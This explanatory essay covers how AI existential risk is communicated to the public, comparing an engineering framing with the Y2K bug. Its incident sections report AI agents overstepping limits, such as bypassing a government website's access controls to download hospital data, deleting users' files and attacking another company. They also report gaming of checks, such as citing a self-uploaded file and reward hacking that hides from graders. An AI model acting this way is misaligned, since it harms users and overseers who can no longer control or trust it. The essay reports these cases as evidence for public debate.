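# Communicating AI existential risk to the general public: the Y2K comparison, the engineering framing and the evidence on what persuades

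## The warning, and why it has been hard to get believed

The extinction warning is the public message that advanced artificial intelligence (AI) poses an existential risk, meaning that it could cause human extinction or a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's control over its future. Scientists, technology executives and campaigners have given the public this warning since at least 2014, but they disagree about how to word it. Experts also disagree about how big the danger is. In a 2023 survey, AI researchers estimated how likely future AI advances were to cause human extinction or a similarly severe and permanent disempowerment. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports that the median answer was 5% and the mean 16.2%, so a minority must have given far higher figures than the rest.

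The basic warning is that people might be unable to stop an AI system more capable than they are if it ended up with the wrong goals. AI companies are trying to build such systems, up to superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds people at nearly all mental tasks, and nobody can yet reliably set their goals. Evan Hubinger leads alignment science, the work of getting AI systems to pursue the goals that people intend, at the AI company Anthropic. In September 2026 he acknowledged that Anthropic has no plan yet for doing this with superintelligence, according to *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026).

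It takes longer to explain why people might be unable to stop it. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) sets out the usual reasoning, which starts from the difficulty of stating exactly what one wants. King Midas asked that everything he touched turn to gold, and then he could not eat. A hospital that told an AI system to shorten the waiting list might find that the system had struck patients off it. Researchers call it misalignment when an AI system pursues goals that its makers or users did not intend. A system will reach almost any goal more easily if it keeps running, gains resources and keeps the goal it has, so a capable system is likely to seek those things whatever its task. Its abilities could also grow quickly. Irving John Good proposed in 1965 that a machine able to improve its own intelligence could do so repeatedly, with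 each round making the next one easier. If people noticed the mistake and tried to switch the system off, it would resist, because being switched off would defeat its goal. If by then it far outdid people at planning and persuasion, they would fail to stop it.

A misaligned AI could cause a disaster without hating anyone. Swoboda and colleagues also describe how people could cause one by misusing AI to make biological or chemical weapons, but misalignment is the more prominent concern in the literature.

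### Sources of disbelief

Anyone hearing this warning for the first time has probably seen something like it in a film. *Exciting, Useful, Worrying, Futuristic* (2020), a study of public attitudes in eight countries, cites a 2016 CBS poll in which only 19% of respondents had seen none of several AI films such as *The Terminator* and *I, Robot*. When the physicist Stephen Hawking gave his warning in December 2014, the AFP news agency's report, by Ingham and Mollard (2014), in *Artificial intelligence*, mentioned HAL 9000, *I, Robot* and the Terminator before quoting him. Eden (2016), in *The Singularity Controversy, Part I*, complained that critics often attacked film plots and thought they had answered the researchers. Nearly all the careful accounts that Eden reviewed reject the robot uprising and warn instead of an AI that is indifferent to people, just as a road crew can flatten an anthill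 without having anything against ants.

The films have at least made the idea familiar and frightening. The eight-country study cites a British survey in which most of eight common stories about AI caused more concern than excitement. But people can find a story worrying without believing that engineers are about to build the AI it describes.

The warning also has no precedent, since no AI system has ever taken over a country, let alone the world. Jean-Gabriel Ganascia, an AI expert in Paris, told Ingham and Mollard that Hawking had no data to support him and was "over the top". The field's forecasting record also made the warning harder to believe. Stuart Armstrong, an Oxford researcher, had written that predictions of true AI within 15 to 25 years went back to the field's founding in 1956, and that as far as he knew none had come true.

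The complaint about data has less force now than in 2014. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each announced that their models had broken out of test environments and gained unauthorised access to real computer systems (Fortune, *'Gambling with our lives'*, 2026). *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) accepts that today's systems do, in certain scenarios, use their limited ability to undermine human control. But it treats this as evidence about component capabilities and does not conclude that current systems could cause a full loss of control, in which people would have no clear way to regain it. A listener still has only argument to go on for the step from these capabilities to a full loss of control.

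The argument is also hard to settle because it is about the future, and neither side can win over a doubtful audience by pointing to something that has already happened. *Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2025) used language models to extract the reasoning of guests on Lex Fridman's interview podcast. It found 209 conclusions about existential risk from AI, 106 of them pessimistic and 87 optimistic. The two camps disagreed mainly about forecasts and about what causes what, and rarely about current facts. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, and Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who thinks that nobody can control superintelligence permanently, agree about the present state of the technology and that extinction would be unacceptable. They disagree about how fast capability will arrive and whether people could recover from a failure. LeCun expects countermeasures to appear,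 as they have after earlier breakthroughs, while Yampolskiy replies that with existential risks there is no second chance.

Yampolskiy's point explains another difficulty with the warning, which is that people must act on it before the harm occurs. Safety rules in aviation and medicine often follow accidents, which show people why the burden is justified. With AI, people would have to accept slower research or stricter rules first, because if the warning is right, there may be nobody left afterwards to learn the lesson.

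People have also doubted the warning because of who was giving it. In January 2015, *AI Has Arrived, and That Really Worries the World's Brightest Minds* (McMillan, 2015) described AI ethics conferences as "long the domain of obscure academics". Eden records a ruder phrase, "rapture of the nerds", which casts the idea as religious prophecy. Famous people and AI companies have since taken up the warning, but Fortune reports that some sceptics see the companies' talk of danger as a way to make their products seem all-powerful. The AI researcher Timnit Gebru, whom Swoboda and colleagues cite, doubts the credibility of people who switch from praising AI's potential to warning of its dangers.

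All of these explanations come from people in or near the dispute. Neither Eden nor Koçak and colleagues asked members of the public why they doubted the warning, so how much each reason matters to them is a guess.

### From *Superintelligence* to September 2026

The first wave of publicity began in 2014 with *Superintelligence*, a book by the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom. The entrepreneur Elon Musk recommended it on Twitter, adding that AI was potentially more dangerous than nuclear weapons. Microsoft's co-founder Bill Gates also said he was concerned, and Shermer's *Apocalypse A.I* quotes both men. Stephen Hawking joined them almost by accident. The BBC's *Stephen Hawking warns artificial intelligence could end mankind* reports that an interviewer asked him about the new software that helped him to speak, and he answered that full AI "could spell the end of the human race". A month later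 Musk addressed a closed-door conference on the subject in Puerto Rico. Later in the decade, the physicist Max Tegmark's *Life 3.0* brought the argument to more general readers.

The fame of the speakers seems to have mattered. *Position* (2024), a paper against unscientific claims about AI's abilities, cites research on social media which found that actual harms from AI did not go viral, while possible risks did when someone with apparent authority, such as Hawking, voiced them.

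OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, letting the public try a capable AI system. The next round of warnings took the form of open letters. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, published "Pause Giant AI Experiments", which asked laboratories to stop training their most powerful systems for at least six months. That May Geoffrey Hinton, whose research underlies modern AI, announced he had left Google so that he could talk about the dangers of AI without considering how this affected the company. The same month hundreds of researchers and executives signed a one-sentence statement that listed the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war.

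In September 2025 Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a research group in Berkeley, published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, whose title is its thesis. A year later Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic with a warning that reached more than 100 million people overnight. Within days, a Politico poll found that a majority saw a real risk (Common Dreams, *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity*, 2026).

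### How to tell whether a message works

We can't tell from that history whether a message caused the rise in concern that followed it, because too much else was changing, especially the technology. Finding out what persuades people takes a more controlled comparison.

Most of the dispute is about framing, or which aspects of a subject to stress. A surgeon can tell a patient that nine in ten people survive an operation or that one in ten dies. The odds are the same, but the patient may decide differently depending on which version they hear. Likewise, a speaker on AI can honestly talk about extinction, about companies that do not understand their own products, or about jobs.

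Researchers compare framings with a message test, in which they show people different messages and then compare their answers. Suppose 200 people sign up for one. A coin toss decides which page each person reads, and 100 get a page about superintelligence while the other 100, the control group, get a page about gardening. Everyone then answers whether AI is a serious danger to humanity. If 46 of the first group say yes and 38 of the second, the estimated effect of the page is 8 percentage points. Subtracting one result from the other is justified because the coin toss spreads worriers, engineers and film fans across both groups at random, so the page is the only systematic difference between them. The groups can still differ by chance. Two groups of 100 who had all read the same page could easily differ by 7 points, so an 8-point result from a test this small would be weak evidence. With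 2,000 people in each group, chance differences would usually be under 2 points.

A study without a control group might question the same 100 readers before and after they read the page. If 30 answered yes before and 46 afterwards, the page would appear to have raised the figure by 16 points. But suppose the people who read about gardening would also have gone from 30 to 38 if they had been asked twice, because the first round of questions set them thinking or because AI was in the news that week. Half of the apparent effect would then have nothing to do with the page, and the researcher would have no way of knowing.

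Kestin and Soares ran a before-and-after survey at a Harvard book event in March 2026. Soares, co-author of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, spoke for about 13 minutes. Greg Kestin, a Harvard physicist, then questioned him and raised counterarguments for about 35 minutes, followed by questions from the audience. Of roughly 180 people present, 89 answered both surveys. Their average estimate of the probability that AI would cause extinction or permanent disempowerment, if companies went on largely unimpeded, rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. Twenty-nine people raised their estimates, six lowered them and the rest didn't change theirs. Among the 15 who had heard only a little about the subject before, nine raised their estimates and none lowered them. The median rose more, from 50% to 70%, partly because people chose between ranges and the middle response moved from the 40–60% range into the next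 one.

Persuasion may well explain some of that movement. The newcomers' answers support this, and the survey took little more than an hour, so outside news is an unlikely cause. Still, everyone in the room knew which answer the speaker would prefer. Kestin and Soares acknowledge that attendees may have felt social pressure to report higher numbers, and that anonymity reduces this pressure but doesn't remove it. They take the rise in stated confidence as further evidence that people really changed their minds, but the same pressure could have raised both answers. The audience was also unusual, since 93% already agreed before the talk that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, compared with 70% of American voters in a 2023 poll.

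The social pressure in that lecture hall is an example of a demand effect, in which people change their answers to fit what they guess the researcher wants to hear. Assigning people to groups at random does not remove it, because the people who read the warning can guess the purpose of the study and the people who read about gardening cannot. Researchers can disguise the purpose, give the control group a text on a related subject, or go back weeks later to see whether the difference has lasted.

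Even a real and lasting change of opinion may have little effect on politics, because a voter can agree that AI might end humanity and still choose a candidate based on housing prices. Salience is how much an issue matters to people compared with other issues. The question "Is AI dangerous?" measures agreement, while asking people to name the country's biggest problems, without giving them a list, comes closer to measuring salience. A message may persuade more people that AI is dangerous without leading more of them to name it as one of those problems.

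People who want to make the warning more persuasive disagree about how to do it. Some favour the engineering framing, which presents AI risk as a continuation of known faults in today's systems, for engineers and regulators to deal with like other safety problems. Some would compare it to the year 2000 computer bug, or Y2K, in which programs that stored years as two digits could read 2000 as 1900. Others would leave out the far future, and with it longtermism, the view that improving the far future is a key moral priority. Yudkowsky and Soares would say plainly that everyone could die. Supporters of a concrete-harms framing would begin with harms that people already notice, such as lost jobs or harm to children. Others think nobody should promote the extinction warning at all.

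## Presenting the risk as an ordinary engineering problem

Aryeh Englander, a mathematician and AI researcher at the Johns Hopkins University Applied Physics Laboratory, was puzzled to keep hearing that outsiders would not take AI risk seriously, because the people he talked to nearly always did. In *On presenting the case for AI risk* (2022), he describes an approach that hardly mentions extinction. He talks about what goes wrong with the AI systems people are already building, and his listeners often infer the larger danger themselves.

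The engineering framing has a lot in its favour. People who hear the extinction warning with no preparation have to accept several strange ideas at once, including superintelligence and a machine with its own goals. A speaker can instead start with something that has already happened, such as an AI system deleting a company's database, which listeners can accept without accepting any theory. The speaker then asks them to agree only that the same fault would do more damage in a system with more ability and more freedom to act. People already reason this way about aircraft and power stations. Even if AI never comes close to killing everyone, listeners will have learned about faults that someone ought to fix.

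### The conversation, step by step

Englander begins with a long list of faults, including weak security against attackers and companies that cut corners because they are racing each other. Four kinds of fault are enough to show his method, and a speaker in 2026 has more recent examples of most of them than he had.

Specification gaming means following instructions literally in a way that defeats their purpose. IT-Online's *OpenAI discloses new agent issues, sets up reporting framework* (2026) describes a case in which a user asked an unreleased OpenAI model for the names of lakes above a certain size, with a citation from the web. The model worked out the right answer with a short program, then uploaded its own file to the internet so that it could cite it. Readers without a technical background can see the problem, because a citation to the model's own file gives the user no independent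 check on the answer.

Side effects are damage to things the task did not mention. In July 2026, several developers reported that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 had deleted their files and databases without permission, according to the OECD's public incident monitor (*OpenAI GPT-5.6 AI Model Deletes User Files and Databases, Causing Data Loss*, 2026).

Robustness is the ability to keep working when conditions differ from those in training. Dario Amodei, who now runs Anthropic, gave an old but clear example in an interview published in *Transcript* (Conn, 2016). A speech recogniser trained on unaccented American voices in quiet rooms can do almost as well as a person on similar speech, but terribly when the speaker has an accent or the room is noisy.

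Testing gaps are faults that a developer's checks miss. *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026) reports that one of OpenAI's internal models got round the access controls on a government website and downloaded 24 years of hospital bed data. A second model, which OpenAI used to grade the work, did not consistently object.

Once his listeners have the faults in mind, Englander explains why they should expect worse. The faults come partly from the complexity of the systems and of the settings where people use them. They also come from optimisation, since a system that searches hard for whatever scores best on its objective tends to find solutions nobody foresaw. Developers are making systems more complex and better at searching, and are deploying them in messier settings. Near the end he adds, almost as an afterthought, that the same problems in a far more powerful system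 could be catastrophic.

Often he doesn't need to add it, because the engineers have already said it themselves. This is probably the cleverest part of the method, since people who have just worked out a conclusion are less likely to suspect the speaker of trying to persuade them.

He then raises the counterarguments himself. He might mention that some people think nobody would be stupid enough to deploy a very powerful system without proper safeguards. His listeners look incredulous, say they have seen that film and it didn't end well, and bring up times when people failed to cooperate against an obvious danger. If they find the counterargument convincing, he argues against it. By then he has started with uncontroversial points and presented the sceptics' view, so he is harder to dismiss as a crank.

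Englander leaves philosophy out unless someone asks. He has a degree in it and enjoys it, but he thinks opening with the far future would put most of these people off. He remembers real resistance in only two situations. In the first, he was describing his own work on long-term risk, so the conversation had to start there. In the second, listeners already knew the longtermist arguments and assumed he was repeating them. Some of them said they were not utilitarians and so had no interest in effective altruism, a movement that tries to do as much good as possible and has taken up AI risk. Others said the whole thing came from nerds who had read too much science fiction.

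Englander avoids sounding like an enthusiast, but he doesn't mind comparisons with films. In a separate forum comment, he wrote that comparing the risk to *The Terminator* had rarely made it less plausible to people he spoke to, and seemed to make it feel more real, especially if he immediately explained the differences.

### What one man's conversations can show

Englander calls his post personal anecdotal evidence that he had not fully thought through, and it should be treated that way. It shows that a speaker can discuss catastrophe with practical people without starting an argument, but it can't establish that the framing was the reason. Englander himself offers two other explanations.

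One is that he usually asks for less. His main aim is to get engineers to do more about the safety of today's AI, and a listener can agree to that without believing anything about extinction. The other is that his audience mostly builds systems for the military, space exploration and public health. They already know that nobody will deploy their work unless it is extremely reliable, so he only has to remind them. He suspects that researchers at a commercial start-up would be harder to persuade, and the general public may differ from both groups.

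He also had no control group. The people who resisted had heard a different opening, but they were also different people, and some had made up their minds before he spoke. Silence is also ambiguous, because an engineer who thinks a guest speaker is exaggerating may not bother to object.

At least one reader reported changing their mind after reading Englander's post. On LessWrong, a forum for debate about AI and rationality, this self-described sceptic wrote that the post had made them realise they disagreed with Eliezer Yudkowsky, not with the concern about misalignment. But the same reader expected AI to improve gradually and thought people would have some time to learn how to control it, though perhaps not enough. That is a much milder belief than Yudkowsky's. The engineering framing may win agreement partly because listeners hear a milder claim than the extinction warning.

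### Versions for a wider audience

The organiser of an effective altruism club at the Rochester Institute of Technology shortened the approach for listeners who do not build anything safety-critical. The short version makes three statements: AI is getting more powerful, it makes a lot of mistakes, and more people are using it. The speaker then asks how to stop it from doing terrible things by accident. This presents extinction as the extreme case of a problem that people would want to solve anyway. The organiser also saw a drawback, because a speaker who wants to explain why AI deserves special attention still has to describe the extreme case.

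The campaign group ControlAI gives its supporters similar advice. Its guide, *Talking to friends and the public*, tells them to start with what AI can do now, move to concerns the listener already has, and only then raise the longer-term danger. It advises them to call the subject a matter of "engineering and policy challenges, not science fiction". It also suggests pointing out that society scrutinises bridges and aircraft closely because failure could kill people, and asking that AI meet the same burden of proof as other high-risk engineering. This looks like a sensible substitute for the professional habits that Englander could rely on, since most people would refuse to board an uncertified aircraft even though few have ever certified one.

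Besides the engineering comparison, ControlAI tells supporters to quote scientists and company heads who talk openly about disaster, such as OpenAI's Sam Altman, who said the bad case is "lights out for all of us". If a conversation that uses both persuades someone, either the comparison or the quotations may be the reason.

### The 2016 paper that made the subject respectable

Researchers had tried this framing on each other some years earlier. In June 2016 many in the field still regarded worry about advanced AI as a distraction, and Andrew Ng, then at the Chinese company Baidu, had compared it to worrying about overpopulation on Mars. That month Amodei, Olah and colleagues published *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), a research agenda on what they called accidents, meaning unintended and harmful behaviour that comes from poor design. They wrote that people could discuss accidents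 productively without invoking superintelligence, and that invoking it could lead to speculation without precision. Olah (2016) announced the paper on Google's research blog in *Bringing Precision to the AI Safety Discussion*, complaining that most earlier discussion had been "very hypothetical and speculative".

"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" uses an imaginary office-cleaning robot to explain five problems. The robot might knock over a vase because going round it takes longer, which is a side effect. If its designers reward it for seeing no mess, it might close its eyes, a form of specification gaming that the paper calls reward hacking. It should throw away sweet wrappers and keep stray phones, but it can't ask a person about every object, so it has to learn good judgement from limited supervision. It must not put a wet mop into an electrical socket while experimenting with ways to mop.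 Habits that suit an office might be dangerous on a factory floor, which is a robustness problem.

Amodei and colleagues expected such problems to become more pressing as more systems learned by trial and error, and as systems worked in more complicated surroundings with less supervision. Englander's claim that the faults grow with the technology is much the same argument.

Two months later Amodei told Conn's interviewer that the reception had been better than he expected. Newspapers presented the paper as the work of serious engineers and did not mention killer robots. Oren Etzioni, a prominent critic of long-term worries about AI, said that these were "the right people asking the right questions". Amodei thought critics like Etzioni had mainly objected to vagueness, because nobody could tell them how to work on the problem, whereas the paper described experiments they could run. He still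 took the extreme scenarios seriously, and said that if a system more powerful than people had the same faults, the result could be the kind of disaster Nick Bostrom described.

This is better evidence than Englander's in one respect, because it includes a known opponent. But Etzioni was judging a research agenda, and praising it did not commit him to any view about extinction. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited* (2024) compared the definitions of three of the problems with real cases and found that the definitions missed important parts of what made those cases difficult. A speaker who uses the list will probably find that real accidents fit it only loosely.

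### Why wouldn't engineers just fix the faults?

A reader of Englander's post, playing devil's advocate, said that faults like these are normal in a young field, just as early aircraft crashed. The reader asked how such failures could kill everyone, since developers would surely fix them long before people used the systems widely enough for that.

Engineers made bridges and aircraft safe largely by studying failures, so comparing AI with them can easily prompt the reply that engineers will make AI safe too. Programmers also began repairing Y2K bugs before the date arrived, and the essay "AI as Normal Technology" rests on similar confidence that people can manage AI as it spreads. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* acknowledges that developers could often correct reward hacking in the simple systems of 2016 without much harm. For example, a company with a faulty advertising system lost some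 revenue until someone replaced the system.

Englander answered that he raises the point deliberately, that his listeners often refute it themselves, and that if they don't, he has earned enough trust by then to argue with them. He didn't say what argument a speaker should use at that stage. His critic suspected that the speaker would have to return to AI agents with misaligned goals and the reasons people might fail to correct them. That seems right, because the framing makes it easy to accept that faults exist and will get worse, but showing that nobody will repair them in time requires much of the material the framing left out.

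Some of that material is still ordinary engineering. Developers can fix only what they notice, and Amodei and colleagues warned that reward hacking often goes undetected inside a larger system. A system that has found an easy way to a high score also has no reason to stop. They suggested planting deliberate weaknesses as trip wires to expose a cheating system, but admitted that a sufficiently capable one might recognise the trap and misbehave only where nobody was looking. If so, finding and repairing faults would become less reliable as systems improved.

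ControlAI's guide compares AI to nuclear power, arguing that designers had to plan containment and cooling before switching a reactor on because nobody can add fundamental safety features afterwards. But operators did add safety equipment to existing reactors after the accidents at Three Mile Island and Fukushima, so a sceptic could use the same example to show that industries learn from disasters. The comparison supports the warning only if the first serious AI accident might be unrecoverable.

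Whether AI risk might be an ordinary engineering problem depends partly on how suddenly dangerous abilities arrive. The sceptic on LessWrong thought that technology develops continuously, which would give engineers weaker systems to practise on. Other readers replied that smooth progress in a design can produce an abrupt change in what it does. One quoted Yudkowsky's example of the first nuclear reactor, which was almost self-sustaining an hour before it became so, but was producing much less power than it did afterwards. If AI is like that, lessons from weak systems may not carry over to the first very strong one.

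The readers also disagreed about how well people would use whatever time they had. One expected governments and companies to do everything they could to monitor and control AI. Another called this wishful thinking and asked whether anyone had done everything they could about the coronavirus. The first replied that no pandemic had ever been monitored more closely, and that humanity had survived this one. A listener who trusts institutions to respond to early warnings can therefore accept every fault on Englander's list and still think extinction is very unlikely.

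### Agreement that changes nothing

Another reader had found, like Englander, that most people accept the case for AI risk when they hear it this way. But as far as the reader could tell, only those already involved in effective altruism had then done anything differently. The reader saw some value in people being glad that someone else is working on the problem, since ideas become mainstream that way, but often wanted them to take a particular action, which they didn't.

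The conversation could even backfire. A further comment described a hypothetical company that hears about today's faults and sets up a safety team to work on biased algorithms. That is progress if the company would otherwise have had no safety team, but it leaves the company worse off if it would otherwise have hired people to study how its models work inside. Having a safety team might also make managers feel entitled to take more risks elsewhere.

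Englander replied that he had seen people become more interested in joining or promoting safety projects, and that he thought such conversations built a culture of safety. Nobody in the exchange had counted anything, so both sides were relying on their impressions.

Other experience suggests that the pessimists are partly right. Seth Baum, who interviewed Amodei for Conn's programme, used to raise social issues with his fellow engineers, and they would tell him that it was nice and he should get back to work. They thought the issues were somebody else's job, though they didn't disagree with him. Amodei did not mind if a large share of researchers felt that way, as long as enough others worked on the problem.

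A former researcher at a large technology company's AI laboratory was more pessimistic. In a comment on *The inordinately slow spread of good AGI conversations in ML*, the researcher recalled that colleagues found it distracting and rude when someone raised the dangers of human-level AI over lunch. The researcher's view was that most scientists take up an ethical problem when the people around them reward it, and that good arguments make little difference. The colleagues were reacting to talk of large-scale risk, so the anecdote does not directly test the engineering framing, but it fits Englander's guess that commercial laboratories would be less receptive than his usual audience.

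A list of technical faults gives the general public little idea what to do. An engineer who accepts the argument can at least test a product more carefully, but a teacher or a nurse has no AI system to redesign. ControlAI addresses this by ending the conversation with policy proposals and a concrete next step.

### What the recorded incidents add

Englander's audience in 2022 had to imagine how clumsy faults could lead to AI that knowingly works around the people in charge, and from there to catastrophe. AI companies and outside researchers have since recorded many cases of AI systems working around people. In June 2025 Yoshua Bengio, one of the most cited AI researchers, warned that current models deceived, cheated and lied (Nolan, 2025, *AI godfather Yoshua Bengio says current AI models are showing dangerous behaviors*). In Transformer's *Yoshua Bengio* (2026), he said that several concerns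 "were only theoretical until this year". *Meta on the simplest case for AI catastrophe* (2026) concludes that articles about AI catastrophe no longer need to sound like science fiction.

The most careful collection of incidents comes from METR, a research group that tests AI systems. Its *Documented AI Agent Incidents* lists 44 cases in which AI agents, which carry out tasks with little supervision, clearly acted against the user's intention. In 25 of them, the agent exceeded its permissions and tried to hide something. METR left out tests designed to provoke misbehaviour, so critics can't object that researchers set out to produce these results.

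The hospital data case shows how such material can help a speaker. When the website rejected the request, the model looked for another way in. The question of whether this was ethical came up more than once in its written reasoning, but the model carried on. People can follow the story without knowing anything about machine learning, and it is much closer to the extinction warning than a speech recogniser that struggles with accents.

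These records also give mixed evidence on whether developers will fix faults in time. None of METR's 44 agents effectively disabled a monitor or erased the evidence, so routine monitoring could have caught them all. In a published disclosure that Forlini quotes, OpenAI said it had tightened its security, improved its grading and cut models off from the live internet during training and evaluation, which is what the devil's advocate predicted.

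But someone has to look for these failures. *OpenAI discloses six new AI misalignment incidents of 'rogue' behaviour* (Martin, 2026) reports that OpenAI learned its agents had attacked the AI start-up Hugging Face only when Hugging Face told it weeks later. Most of the 19 incidents that OpenAI had published by mid-October 2026 dated from May or June, and the company did not discover or disclose them until months later. *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (SiliconANGLE, 2026) describes another case, in which outside researchers reported about 17,000 posts by OpenAI's agents on a German wiki that had been almost idle for a decade. OpenAI then admitted that it had not made the episode public.

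Bengio explained why undetected faults might also grow. Forlini quotes him as saying that when the program scoring a model's work misses the cheating, it rewards the model anyway, which makes the model more likely to cheat next time. This is a good example for speakers who want to answer the devil's advocate without philosophy.

They should be careful with numbers, though. OpenAI said its reports do not show how often misalignment occurs (Global News, *OpenAI reports 6 more AI "misalignment" incidents after Hugging Face breach*). METR chose 18 of its cases as the most interesting from a larger pool of cheating attempts, took most of the others from documents published by two companies, and could not rule out worse incidents that nobody had reported. Common Dreams (2026) covered a British study in which complaints of AI "scheming" rose nearly fivefold in six months. The researchers gathered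 those complaints from posts on X, so part of the rise could come from more people using agents or posting about them.

METR's catalogue also limits the claim. Some of the incidents came close in severity to what an agent would need to set up a small copy of itself outside its developers' control, but keeping that copy running against a determined effort to shut it down appeared well beyond anything the agents had shown. A speaker who describes the incidents but omits this finding would mislead listeners about how near the danger is.

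The incidents may have done more than talk to get people to act. Martin reports that the Hugging Face attack helped drive a debate about slowing AI development, in which Amodei called for a pause and Altman, Elon Musk and Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis echoed him. These men had known the arguments for a decade or more, so their response is a poor guide to how a newcomer would react. Other AI executives responded to the same events by saying no slowdown was needed.

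## What happened with the year 2000 bug, and the opposite lessons drawn from it

Y2K is likely to come to mind as a case in which engineers repaired a dangerous fault before it did much harm. But many people remember it as a panic over nothing, so a speaker who compares AI to Y2K can't be sure which lesson the audience will take.

### The bug

Suppose that in 1997 a shop's card terminal checks whether a card is valid by subtracting the current year from the expiry year. A card that expires in 2000 has 2000 − 1997 = 3 years left, but a terminal that stores only the last two digits of each year calculates 00 − 97 = −97 and rejects the card as 97 years out of date. Martyn Thomas, a software engineer, led international Y2K work at the consulting firm Deloitte for several years in the 1990s. In *What Really Happened in Y2K?* (2017), he says that about one in ten of Visa's terminals could not handle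 such cards.

Programs miscalculated ages in the same way. In *New Initials, Old Issues* (2026), the historian Zachary Loeb gives the example of someone born in 1950, whose age in 2000 would come out as 00 − 50 = −50. A program that produced a number like this might carry on, save it among good data or stop working, and predicting which was nearly impossible.

Programmers had sensible reasons for storing years as two digits. In the 1960s they often kept data on 80-column punched cards, computer memory was expensive, and they didn't expect anyone to be running their programs decades later. Alan Greenspan, who chaired the US central bank, reportedly told Congress in 1998 that he had written such programs and had been proud of the space he saved. In 1971 the computer scientist Robert Bemer urged "extreme caution" about two-digit years, but governments and most companies did little until the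 mid-1990s.

### Finding and repairing the faults

Some systems failed years early because they had to handle dates beyond 1999 or people born before 1900. In 1992 a 104-year-old American woman was invited to join a class for four-year-olds because a computer had her birth year as 88. One insurer offered customers cover that ran from 1996 to 1900.

Engineers could find such faults in advance by setting a system's clock forward. In mid-1997 the carmaker Chrysler turned the clocks at one of its assembly plants to 31 December 1999. The security system then let nobody in or out, and the time clocks stopped working, so the company couldn't have paid its staff. When engineers ran the same test on the systems for London's Millennium Dome, error messages scrolled off the screen faster than anyone could read them. Thomas also tells of a Swedish nuclear utility whose computers shut down its reactor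 when it tried the test in 1998. He took that story from a website, so it is weaker evidence than the Chrysler test, which the company's chairman described himself.

Other tests found far fewer problems. The food company Kraft checked 832 industrial controllers and found that about 83 of them used dates at all. Of those, 4%, or about three controllers, had a problem with the year 2000. Kraft still had to find them, because if it couldn't be sure that a production line had cooked food properly, it would have to destroy the food.

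Technical staff understood the danger well before their bosses did. In a British survey of 535 organisations in May 1995, 70% of IT managers were fully aware of the problem, compared with 15% of senior managers. Auditors did a lot to change that. By 1997 most audit firms had warned clients that they couldn't approve accounts in the usual way without assurance that critical systems would keep working. Visa also planned to fine banks that couldn't process the new cards. The newspaper report that Thomas quotes put the fines at between £600 and £100,000 a month, depending on the volume of business.

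In February 1999 governments set up the International Y2K Cooperation Center under United Nations auspices, with World Bank funding. The Center (2000) described its job as making other people's repairs more efficient. It passed information about working methods and progress among national coordinators in more than 170 countries.

Nobody knows what all this cost. Thomas gives a worldwide range of $300 billion to $500 billion and admits that the evidence for it is poor. *Y2K Aftermath* (2000), a report by the Senate Special Committee on the Year 2000 Technology Problem, put the American share at about $100 billion.

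### What still failed

The same committee identified more than 250 glitches in some 75 countries, according to Deseret News' *Leap day arrives with few computer glitches worldwide*. Most were trivial. A video shop in New York State billed a customer $91,250, as if the film had been kept for a hundred years. A botched Y2K repair left the Pentagon unable to process intelligence from its satellites for about two and a half hours.

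At least one failure was serious. In January 2000, a computer system used in nine British hospitals began miscalculating the ages of pregnant women, and more than 150 of them received wrong results from tests for Down's syndrome. Women at high risk were told that they needed no further tests. The fault was discovered only when a health visitor in Yorkshire noticed an unusually high number of babies with the condition.

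Thomas's list of failures also includes 15 nuclear reactor shutdowns, which is probably wrong. Modern Power Systems reported 16 computer glitches at nuclear plants worldwide, mostly in monitoring and data transfer, all of which staff quickly fixed. A spokesman for the American regulator said no plant in the country had a problem that disrupted its performance (EHS Today's *Nuclear Plants Sail Smoothly Through Y2K* (2000)). The IAEA's *No Immediate Y2K Implications for Safety of Nuclear Power Plants* (2000) reported no incident anywhere with implications for safety. Perhaps someone reported a count of glitches as a count of shutdowns. Thomas's source is no longer online.

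### Was it a false alarm?

Less than 12 hours after the new year reached the US mainland, officials were answering questions about whether they had exaggerated the danger, according to UPI's *Major Y2K problems remain spotty, minor* (2000). John Koskinen, who ran the American government's Y2K effort, replied that without the repairs, systems in telecommunications and finance "would simply have not functioned". The Irish Times' *An epic global disaster that failed to materialise* asked whether everyone had fallen for the biggest con of all time, since Russia, China and small African nations had spent little and had few problems.

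The Australian economist John Quiggin developed this suspicion into an argument in *The Y2K scare* (2005). He concentrates on Italy, which is harder to dismiss than a poor country with few computers. Italy's official Y2K body did not meet until February 1999, and months before the deadline its head estimated that only 15% of Italians knew what the bug was. A British task force advised travellers to stay away from Italy around the new year, but nothing much went wrong there. The many small businesses and schools in English-speaking countries that had done nothing to prepare also avoided disaster. Quiggin concludes that most organisations should have followed a policy of "fix on failure", repairing faults as they appeared, with expensive checks reserved for a few critical systems.

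He also thinks people could have known this in advance. The consultancy Gartner had predicted that 35% of failures would come during 1999, as accounting systems began to deal with the 2000 financial year. That implied about twice as many failures in 2000 as in 1999. No critical system was known to have failed in 1999, so the same ratio implied that none would fail in 2000. This is a good argument against the alarm of late 1999, but a weaker one against the earlier repairs, which may partly explain why 1999 was so quiet.

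Thomas replies that the latecomers benefited from everyone else's work. Suppliers had already corrected products that they sold around the world. Repair tools had improved so much that fixing a line of business software, which cost one or two dollars in 1996, eventually cost a few cents. The Cooperation Center adds that early starters had tested lifts, power stations and chemical plants without knowing where the faults might be. They found serious risks in only a few situations, so late starters could go straight to those.

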